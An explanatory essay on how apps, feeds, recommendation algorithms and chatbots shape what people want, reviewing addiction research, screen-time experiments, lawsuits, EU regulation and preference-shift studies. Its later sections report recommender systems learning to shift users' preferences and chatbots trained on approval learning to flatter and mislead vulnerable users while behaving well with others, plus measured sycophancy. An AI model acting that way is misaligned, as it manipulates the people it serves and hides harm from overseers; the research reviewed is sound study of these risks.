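An app maker can show two versions of a screen to different users, see within days which one brings more people back, and then give everyone that version. Firms that advertise on television may wait months to learn whether a campaign worked, and many of the brands Shapiro and colleagues studied seem to have misjudged whether theirs did. Unlike packaged food, an app can also remind people to use it.

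### Prompts, endless feeds and uncertain rewards

In 1998 B. J. Fogg, a researcher at Stanford University, proposed studying "persuasive computers", interactive technology intended to change people's attitudes or behaviour. The term covered programs that help people exercise as well as programs that sell things. In a later model, Fogg argued that people do something when they have some motivation, find it easy enough and receive a prompt, all at the same moment.

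A notification prompts people who already want, to some degree, to know who has written to them, and they can respond with one tap. Endless scrolling makes it easier to continue. New posts load before readers reach the bottom of the page, so they don't have to decide to carry on, only to stop. Autoplay does the same for video. Both features can keep people reading or watching without making them want the next post or video more.

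Designers can also make rewards unpredictable. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals rewarded with food after a varying number of responses kept responding for a long time once the food stopped, perhaps partly because they had little way of telling that it had stopped. If every glance at a phone turned up a message, a single glance without one would suggest that messages had stopped. But if each glance has only a one-in-ten chance of turning up a message, ten glances in a row will turn up nothing about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a run of empty glances gives little reason to stop checking.

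Slot machines pay out unpredictably too. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied them in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Manufacturers had replaced levers with buttons and coins with credits so people could play faster and for longer. Heavy gamblers told her they played mainly to stay in "the zone", a state of absorption in which their worries disappeared, rather than to win.

The European Commission now describes TikTok in similar terms, saying that it constantly "rewards" users with new content and shifts them into "autopilot mode", according to TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*. But the resemblance to a slot machine is not evidence of harm, since fishing and opening the post also bring uncertain rewards and few people worry about those.

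### Wanting more without liking it more

Schüll's gamblers seem to want something they do not much enjoy. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) explains how this could happen. In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. To test this, Berridge's group needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how much an animal chose to eat, so they used facial expressions. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats react in much the same way when an experimenter puts a solution into their mouths.

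Drugs that block dopamine did not change the rats' reactions to sugar. The group then used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate or drank on their own, yet they still licked their lips normally at a sweet taste. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats worked harder for food and ate more of it but showed no more pleasure. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", the pull towards a reward, not "liking", the pleasure of getting it.

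Their theory of addiction adds that repeated drug use makes this system more reactive in vulnerable people, sometimes for years. Anything they associate with the drug can then set off a strong urge to take it, even if they enjoy it no more than before, or enjoy it less. The urge need not be conscious. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose or another for salt water. They insisted both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more often.

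Economists usually infer that people who use a product more are getting more out of it. This inference fails if wanting can grow without enjoyment growing too, because someone who checks their phone twice as often as last year may get no more enjoyment from it. Galbraith's image of the man with the demons would then describe a real process, in which using a product strengthens the want it satisfies.

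The animal evidence is mixed. According to *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, drugs that block one kind of dopamine receptor make rats lick sugar water in shorter bursts. Diluting the sugar has the same effect, so the drugs may be reducing pleasure after all. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* gives a possible answer for tests of this kind: a rat has to approach the spout and choose to drink, so its licking reflects motivation as well as pleasure.

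Applying the theory to apps is a bigger step than applying it to addictive drugs, which act on the brain chemically. Even among people who try heroin, only 25 to 40% become addicted. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* extends the distinction between wanting and liking to gambling, which involves no drug. It links wanting to the anticipation of a reward and liking to the response when the reward comes. To extend the distinction to a social media feed, researchers would have to follow new users for months and measure their urge to open the app separately from their enjoyment of using it.

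### Paying people to use their phones less

People can also use an app more than they would choose to in advance, whether or not they enjoy it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested for this with about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. An app on the participants' phones recorded their total time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

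Allcott and colleagues offered to pay a randomly chosen quarter of participants about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. This group used the six apps for 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the others. After the payments ended, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. App use therefore seems to be partly a habit, which weakens when people interrupt it.

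The group had learned of the payment three weeks before it began. They correctly predicted that cutting down would also reduce their later use, so they had a reason to start early and make the paid weeks easier. But their early reduction was only 12% of what Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for people who take full account of their habits.

In a second part of the experiment, some participants, again chosen at random, could set a daily time limit for each app. Nobody paid them to set limits, but in the final weeks 78% still had limits that would have restricted their earlier use. Over 12 weeks their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. Someone who gives up money to limit her use of an app probably rejects, on reflection,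 some of her desire to use it, which suggests some loss of personal autonomy.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control accounts for 31% of the time people spend on these apps, about twice the reduction that the limits produced. The difference comes from habit. In the first three weeks the limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day, which the model takes as the direct effect of temptation. But use also feeds on itself. By the model's estimates, each minute a day that people keep up in the long run adds about 0.49 of a minute through habit, which in turn adds 0.49 of that, and so on. The total is

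24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

or 31% of 153.

If this were right, the limits should have worked better over time as people's habits faded, but their effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues point out this conflict and suggest that people may have become less motivated to keep to their limits. The 16% was measured directly, while the 31% depends on a model that does not fit one of the experiment's own findings. The sample is also a problem, because participants volunteered through Facebook and Instagram advertisements early in the pandemic, and most said the pandemic had increased their phone use.

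"Addiction" is also a strong word for what the experiment measured. Allcott and colleagues use it for any combination of habit and weak self-control, a definition broad enough to include much snacking. Robinson and Berridge reserve "compulsive addiction" for intense urges that persist despite dire consequences. Before any intervention, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse. But 41% often or always had at least one of the more serious symptoms on a standard list that includes relapse and withdrawal. The payments improved participants' concentration but had no clear effect on their happiness, anxiety or depression. Many people seem to waste some time on their phones, and a smaller number have a serious problem.

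### Users who would pay to be rid of a platform

People with perfect self-control might still use a platform they wished did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such people among American college students in 2023. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much they would have to be paid to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which suggests students value both platforms highly.

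The students then considered a plan in which all participating students at their university, including themselves, would leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. On average, users were willing to pay $24 for this to happen with TikTok and $6 with Instagram.

The two answers are consistent because they compare staying with different alternatives. In the first case, a student who leaves is cut off while her friends carry on. In the second, there is much less to be cut off from. Taking a campus without the platform as zero, the averages imply these values for four weeks:

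| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except the student | −$79 | −$53 |

The bottom row is the middle row minus the payment for leaving alone. A student in this position is right to use TikTok, because leaving by herself would make her $55 worse off, but she is also right to wish it did not exist. The novels in Hayek's example have no such effect, because a person who never reads Austen loses little when other people do.

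Students who did not use the platforms gave similar answers. They would pay an average of $65 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wanted a platform gone why they stayed, and the most common answer was fear of missing out. The same experiment with map apps, which people mostly use alone, found no trap.

A platform in this position can grow without becoming more enjoyable, because each new user makes staying away a little worse for everyone else and so strengthens their desire to join. Firms also gain by making non-users feel left out. Bursztyn and colleagues mention Apple's green message bubbles, which show iPhone owners which of their friends have another kind of phone. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, goes further and argues that platforms do not need to addict anyone if they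 can make leaving worse than staying. But someone who stays for fear of missing out may also scroll for an hour longer than she meant to.

Bursztyn and colleagues had told students that the mass departure might go ahead if two-thirds of their university signed up. No university reached that threshold, and the departure never took place. The researchers concede that what they told students came close to deception. Because students had been told the departure might happen, their answers were not purely hypothetical, but nobody had to give up a platform. Those asked about Instagram put the chance of a mass departure at about 45%, and students who thought it more likely were keener to see the platform go. This counts against the idea that they were making an empty gesture.

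It is less clear how many users are trapped. By the payment measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off without the platform. But when asked directly if they would prefer a world without it, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, according to Bursztyn and colleagues' policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026). Two measures of the same attitude should not differ this much, or in opposite directions. The median Instagram user would also have had to be paid $10 to accept the mass departure, so the case for a trap is weaker there than it appears from the average. About half of the users invited to take part refused, and 39% of the Instagram users who refused wanted a world without it.

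Some students may also have disapproved of TikTok and wanted to take it away from other people. The comparison with map apps rules out a general dislike of phones, but not disapproval of TikTok in particular.

### Courts, regulators and age limits

Lawmakers have mostly focused on addiction. In 2019 the US senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban endless scrolling and autoplay on social media and limit people to 30 minutes a day unless they changed the setting. The bill did not pass, and the dispute moved to the courts.

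On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction*, the jurors decided by ten votes to two that features such as endless scrolling, autoplay, beauty filters and recommendations were a design defect that made the platforms addictive. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial without admitting wrongdoing.

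The jury saw internal documents about recruiting children. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that one read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." This is good evidence of what Meta was trying to do, but it doesn't show how well the design worked on children in general.

This was a civil case, so nobody was found guilty of a crime, despite some headlines. It was a test case for more than 2,000 similar lawsuits, but its outcome does not decide the others. The jury judged what two products did to one person, not how many users are addicted or whether heavy use is a medical disorder. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told the court that problematic use is real but differs from clinical addiction. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M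 Addiction Verdict* reports. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties. The jury found that the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Because that verdict rests partly on concealment, it is weaker evidence on whether design creates compulsion.

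Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission does not have to show that any particular user is addicted. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor properly reduced the risks of endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission suggested phasing out endless scrolling and adding effective breaks, including at night, and objected that users could easily dismiss TikTok's existing screen-time tools. Allcott and colleagues' experiment gives this objection some support, since most participants who set limits could not override them at once, and their use fell.

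The Commission issued further preliminary findings in July, on the protection of minors. In November it issued others on how TikTok's recommendations can lead users through long runs of harmful videos, according to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026). TikTok can reply before the Commission makes a final decision. Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026) explains that if the Commission decides against TikTok, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*.

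Some governments have turned to age limits. Australia began barring under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms in December 2025, and by March 2026 the United Kingdom was running a pilot to see how a similar ban might work, according to The News International's *‘Addictive by design’*.

An age limit could help with the collective trap in a way that a personal time limit cannot. A child whose parents forbid Instagram is in the worst position in the table, while a child whose whole class is off it is close to the best. However, Bursztyn and colleagues studied only adults, and one of their results suggests that a ban would be hard to enforce. When they told students that everyone else taking part would be asked to leave too, TikTok users still wanted an average of $39 to leave, so each would have been tempted to stay while the others left. Children may feel the same temptation, and Meta's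 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged at the Los Angeles trial that a "meaningful number of people" already lie about their age to use Instagram.

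## Recommendation algorithms that change what users want, 2016–2026

A recommendation algorithm selects what an app shows people, usually by predicting which posts, videos or products each person will click. The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularised the argument that such an algorithm may change people's tastes as well as serve them.

An algorithm trained to get as many clicks as possible can improve by finding things that users already like. It can also improve if users become easier to predict or please. Russell suggested that people with extreme political views click more predictably, and that algorithms were therefore making their users more extreme. The incentive can be shown with arithmetic alone, but his claim about real users needs evidence.

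Suppose a user clicks item A with probability 0.6, however often it appears. They click item B with probability 0.4 at first, but each showing of B raises that probability by 0.05, up to 0.9.

| Number of showings | Expected clicks if the system always shows A | Expected clicks if it always shows B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 30 | 18 | 24.25 |

Showing B earns half a click less than showing A over the first four showings, but makes up the difference by the ninth. A system that maximises only the chance of the next click will therefore always show A, while one that maximises total clicks over more than nine showings will show B. By the eleventh showing, the user clicks B with probability 0.9, although nobody at the company intended to change the user's tastes.

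We cannot tell from the numbers whether the change is good or bad, since B could be jazz or conspiracy theories. The user's tastes may not even have changed. Stigler and Becker would probably say that a user who clicks B more often may just have found out what it is like.

### Incentives that nobody intended

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, explain how an algorithm that ignores the future might still change its users. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the algorithm's results, and hidden if the algorithm learns as though the incentive did not exist. Showing B would improve results over 30 showings, so the incentive to show it is present, but it is hidden from an algorithm that learns only from the next click.

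Krueger and colleagues tested whether a different training method could reveal a hidden incentive. In their test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises its score by half a point now but lowers it by a full point in the next round. A program that learns only from its immediate reward should defect, and with ordinary training the programs nearly always did.

The researchers then trained many copies of the program at once and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the copies now cooperated, even though each still learned only from its immediate reward. Those that happened to cooperate had done better over several rounds, so more of them survived.

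Companies do something similar when they test several versions of an algorithm and keep the most successful. If one version shows A and another happens to show B, the first will be ahead after five showings and the second after 30. A company that runs the longer test will keep the version that changes its users, even if neither version plans ahead.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which readers became more interested in any topic the site showed them. Selecting among copies of the program made its predictions more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Because the researchers had built this influence into the simulation, the result shows what an algorithm might exploit but is not evidence of how real readers behave. They tried to remove the incentive by moving each program between groups of readers, so that it could not benefit from changes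 it had caused. This worked in the simpler tests but not on the simulated news site.

Other algorithms plan ahead by design. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) showed that a standard algorithm of this kind could learn to shift the preferences of simulated users. This matters in practice because companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on recommendation systems that learn to maximise engagement over longer periods.

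Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version of the two-item result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Suppose a system can permanently change a person's preferences with a single action, and the changed person gives the system a higher average reward in the long run. Over a long enough period, the system's best strategy is to change the person, however much reward it loses at first, because a steady gain eventually outweighs any fixed loss.

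Making algorithms consider only the next click is not necessarily safer, because it rewards clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust the site less later. A system that looks further ahead can account for this loss of trust, and YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning period removes every incentive to influence people.

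### Change compared with what?

A preference shift is a change in what users want that the system itself causes, so to measure one, researchers need to know what users would have wanted without the system. Suppose a user's chance of clicking item B rises from 0.4 to 0.9. If the user's friends would have raised it to 0.7 anyway, the system caused only 0.2 of the rise.

Researchers also have to choose whether to judge the result by the user's original tastes or by the tastes they end up with. Thirty showings of B are worth 12 clicks (30 × 0.4) under the original tastes, so A is better with 18. The same showings of B are worth 27 clicks under the final tastes, which makes B better.

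Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed two baselines. One was the user's initial preferences. The other was the preferences they would have developed if the system had shown them items at random, which served as a rough substitute for having no recommendation system. In a simulation, they scored what users chose by their preferences at the time and by each baseline:

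| System | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead got the most engagement, but users would have disliked its choices if they had kept their initial preferences. The penalised system did much better by both baselines, partly because the researchers had trained it to do so. It got 30% less engagement, a loss that the researchers describe as slight but that few companies that depend on advertising would accept. They also designed the simulated users so that shifting their preferences would increase engagement, and they acknowledge that this may not be true of all real users.

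Neither users' initial preferences nor random recommendations are obviously the right baseline for judging harm. If any departure from initial preferences counts as harm, then learning to enjoy Jane Austen does too. Random items are not neutral, because people without a recommendation system would still hear from friends, newspapers and advertisers.

In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for a system that can influence people, and found serious problems with all of them. A system that serves someone's final preferences is free to manipulate them, since a successfully manipulated person will approve. Serving their initial preferences can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there anyway.

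A more cautious rule lets the system influence a person only if every version of that person it could bring about would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. But a man might hate conspiracy theories now and love them if he saw enough of them. His present self wants the system never to show him any, while his possible future self wants it to show him nothing else. Because the two disagree, the rule allows the system only to do nothing.

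Carroll and colleagues add that the mathematics may not determine which preferences should count. The same numbers can represent turning someone into a conspiracy theorist or changing them in a way most people would welcome. Christman's test avoids this problem because it depends on how the change came about, but people can't easily judge an algorithm's influence when they never see what it left out.

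### What experiments with real people found

Researchers have tested how feeds affect real people by changing what they see, usually by replacing an algorithm's selection with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first and serves as a practical baseline. The effects on time spent on a platform, on what people think and on what they later seek out have been quite different from one another.

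The evidence is clearest for time spent. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, run with Meta during the 2020 American election, that gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content, so the experiment changed much more than the order of the posts.

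Despite this, the experiment had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes or polarisation. Related experiments that showed people less content from sources that shared their politics, or removed reshared content, did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with videos. They built a copy of YouTube that used its real recommendations and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, some participants got recommendations that mostly shared the slant of the video they had just watched, while others got an even mix. In the fourth, some participants watched a series of increasingly extreme videos.

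The recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they watched, but had no substantial effect on their views about gun control or the minimum wage. The first video, which the researchers chose, somewhat affected moderates, so the surveys could detect at least some changes. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania. In the two-item example, a system that changes its users looks worse than the alternative at first, so a short experiment could easily miss the effect that Russell feared.

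These results are evidence against the idea that recommendations quickly radicalise most people, but they are weaker evidence about gradual change. The Meta experiment was further limited because it took the algorithm away from people who had already used it, perhaps for years. Removing it for a few months might not reverse any lasting effect it had on them.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

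Twitter, now called X, introduced its feed algorithm in 2016. By 2023 users could choose between that feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, were able to test the effect in both directions without the company's help. They paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a feed chosen at random. Some users had to switch and others kept the feed they already had. The table shows how those who switched differed from those who did not, in percentage points:

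| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of turning it off were. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

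The last row suggests why the effects were so lopsided. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow them. Others turned the algorithm off but kept following the same accounts, so they went on seeing those posts. Gauthier and colleagues also checked people's chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. Among users who had started on that feed, those who spent the seven weeks on the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in it than those who stayed on the chronological feed.

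This makes the null result from Facebook and Instagram less reassuring. It also means a chronological feed is not a clean baseline for anyone who has used an algorithmic one, because the algorithm has already influenced whom they follow.

The difference may also reflect who was using the chronological feed before the experiment. Only about a quarter of participants were, and they had deliberately chosen it, so they may have reacted differently from other users for reasons the researchers could not measure. The comparison of followed accounts is fairly small too, with 556 people in the group where turning on the algorithm had an effect.

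The study is the best evidence here that a commercial feed can have lasting effects, but it shows lasting change in behaviour more clearly than in taste. Someone may keep following an account because they enjoy it or because they never got round to removing it. Views about a foreign president are opinions, not wants. The change in which issues people thought most important is closer to a change in wants, but the researchers measured it only once, at the end of the seven weeks.

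The study also does not show Russell's mechanism at work, in which an algorithm learns to change users because changed users click more. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, which fits a system that favours engaging content. But the feed's political slant could have come from what users found engaging, or from the company's own decisions. Researchers have demonstrated Russell's mechanism in simulations, but none of these experiments on feeds tested it.

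Two other projects tested what happens when a ranking favours particular content. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) used simulations and experiments with hundreds of people, whose actions changed the rankings. The experiments tested part of the argument on real people, though not on a commercial platform.

The other project used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds, which did affect how they felt about the opposing party. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that the experiment took place at the most heated stage of the 2024 American election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics. The result shows that a feed can change such feelings, but it doesn't show that X's own algorithm does so.

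### Proposals for limiting the influence

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2022 that companies could test an algorithm for preference shifts before releasing it, by using records of past behaviour to predict how users would change. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) want designers to go further and take responsibility for how people's preferences develop. They cite evidence that people come to like an option more after choosing it, and that preferences depend on how someone asks about them. If so, every design affects preferences, and designers can only try to influence them in acceptable ways.

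Among other things, Kanwal and Tran want limits on manipulation, and they want people to be able to endorse, on reflection, the changes in their desires. The endorsement condition resembles Frankfurt's and Christman's tests, and like Frankfurt's it can fail if the system also changes what people endorse.

Other proposals rely on users to steer the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who can decide whether to start watching something but not when to stop. Suppose a tempting video holds a woman's attention for 20 minutes on average and a more worthwhile one for 10. If she always accepts the worthwhile video, she has to refuse the tempting one more than half the time before the algorithm gets more viewing time by offering the worthwhile one.

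A user who refuses a video gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the others end up serving the algorithm's goal. A button that takes a little effort to press and only signals disapproval would make it much easier for users to steer the algorithm, because they could express disapproval without giving up the video. It would help people who know they are watching something they don't value, but not people whose values have already changed.

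Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model users who notice their opinions drifting and respond by clicking less. A user might, for example, halve their chance of clicking whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it started. In this model, clicking less limits the drift, although friends who still follow the recommendations can pass on some of the recommendations' influence.

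The strategy works partly because the model assumes that people's opinions move back towards their starting point when they stop clicking. On X, people who went without the algorithm for seven weeks showed no detectable shift back, perhaps because they still followed the same accounts. To undo the algorithm's influence, users might therefore have to review whom they follow as well as ignore its recommendations.

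## Chatbots and the demand for their company, 2022–2026

A chatbot composes its reply for one person, from what that person has just typed. No television advertiser could do this, and a recommendation algorithm can only choose among posts and videos that already exist. A woman who is thinking of leaving her job can explain her reasons, mention that she is frightened, and get an answer to both, then another argument if she objects.

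OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon used it and its rivals for company as well as work. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. About 4% did so every day. Most had used general-purpose chatbots rather than services that sell companionship.

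### Training on approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval. Usually, people rate or compare replies, and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. Developers have mostly paid people to do this, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a thumbs-up from a user costs nothing. Most people judge a reply soon after reading it, so advice that pleases them today but harms them next month can still score well.

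Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, some of whom would reward harmful replies. The chatbots learned to flatter and mislead these users. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with most of the others. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the harmful replies. The researchers had built the weaknesses into the simulated users, so the experiment doesn't measure how often commercial chatbots learn to do the same.

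In ordinary training, the people who rate a chatbot's replies are often not the people who will use it. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that this serves minorities badly. If 60% of raters like blunt answers and 40% like careful qualifications, the chatbot learns to be blunt with everyone. Gârbacea therefore wants chatbots to learn each user's preferences, within safety limits that apply to all users, and accepts that this could make psychological manipulation easier. A general limit can forbid encouraging self-harm, but it is harder to write one for a chatbot that learns how a particular lonely man likes to be comforted and so leaves him wanting more.

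### Flattery

Researchers use "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a quarrel. The readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so these rates may no longer hold.

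Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to endorse the participant's actions or to disapprove of them. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot were about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of consulting it again 13% higher.

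None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism putting people off. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers only to whether people said, after a single exchange, that they would return. But a company that keeps whichever version of its chatbot brings the most people back would have a reason to keep the flattering one.

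Labelling the advice as AI-written may not help much. In another of the experiments, some people believed a reply came from an AI, while others believed the same reply came from a person. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but its flattery influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much.

Flattery could also create a need for the chatbot indirectly. Someone who never makes up with a friend has one fewer person to talk to and more reason to talk to a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues did not follow anyone long enough to find out whether this happens.

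### A month with warm and cold chatbots

Kirk and colleagues followed people for a month. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that researchers can download and modify. While such a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, and changing these numbers changes what it writes. The researchers trained a further list, called a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cold. During conversations they added a multiple of this vector to the model's own numbers:

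new values = original values + λ × steering vector

With λ at 1, the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and took a personal interest in the user. At 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was formal and distant. In a preliminary study with 297 people, raising λ made the model seem more sociable with little loss of coherence. The method also kept the model's manner steady when users asked it to change, which written instructions often failed to do.

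The 2,028 adults in the main trial were representative of the British population. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 stayed to the end.

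Another 1,506 people had one session with a model and answered further questions roughly a month later. People were not randomly assigned to the month-long or single-session group, so differences between the groups are only associations.

| Outcome | Result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model | 7.4 points higher with warm models | Randomised |
| How much they liked it | 5.4 points higher with warm models | Randomised |
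| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points higher with warm models | Randomised |
| Feeling that the model understood them | 10.3 points higher with warm models | Randomised |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.83 points higher with warm models | Randomised |
| Emotional and social health | No detectable difference between warm and cold models | Randomised |
| Choosing to say goodbye to the model at the end | Odds about twice as high after a month as after one session | Association |
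| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | Higher after a month than after one session | Association |
| Sadness at parting and intention to seek AI companionship | Sadder people had stronger intentions | Association |

All the points in the table are on scales from 0 to 100, and "warm" and "cold" mean λ above and below zero.

People found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap narrowed because ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points in all, while ratings of the cold models rose by nearly 4. People found both kinds equally helpful throughout.

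Attachment, as measured by sadness at the end of each week's conversations, instead increased over the month. It increased faster with warm models, even though people felt less and less understood. This resembles the split between wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge found in addiction. But most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model. Sadness at losing something also differs somewhat from an urge to use it, and the participants were paid to use the model every weekday.

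The increase in people's intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence of a new want. At the end of the month, people marked how likely they were to seek an AI companion on a scale from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this". After adjustment for their answers before the trial, those with warm models averaged 5.83 percentage points higher than those with cold models. This is a difference in average rated likelihood, not in the share of people who wanted a companion. Some of the difference may come from cold models putting people off. A single session had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

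Even so, this experiment is more direct evidence that a technology can create a want than birth records from Brazil or the accounts people follow on X. Kirk and colleagues asked people about the want itself and randomly assigned them to models. The effect was strongest at λ = 0.5, and they estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved much like theirs at λ = 0.28. The topic of conversation mattered at least as much as the model's manner. People who discussed emotional matters ended up 7.5 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than those who discussed politics.

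The researchers also sorted people by whether their wanting and liking had gone up or down, counting any change, however small. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency. Both rose for 45%, as would be expected if people were simply enjoying the company. About four more people in every hundred showed the dependency pattern with a warm model than with a cold one, so most of the 23% would probably have shown it with a cold model too.

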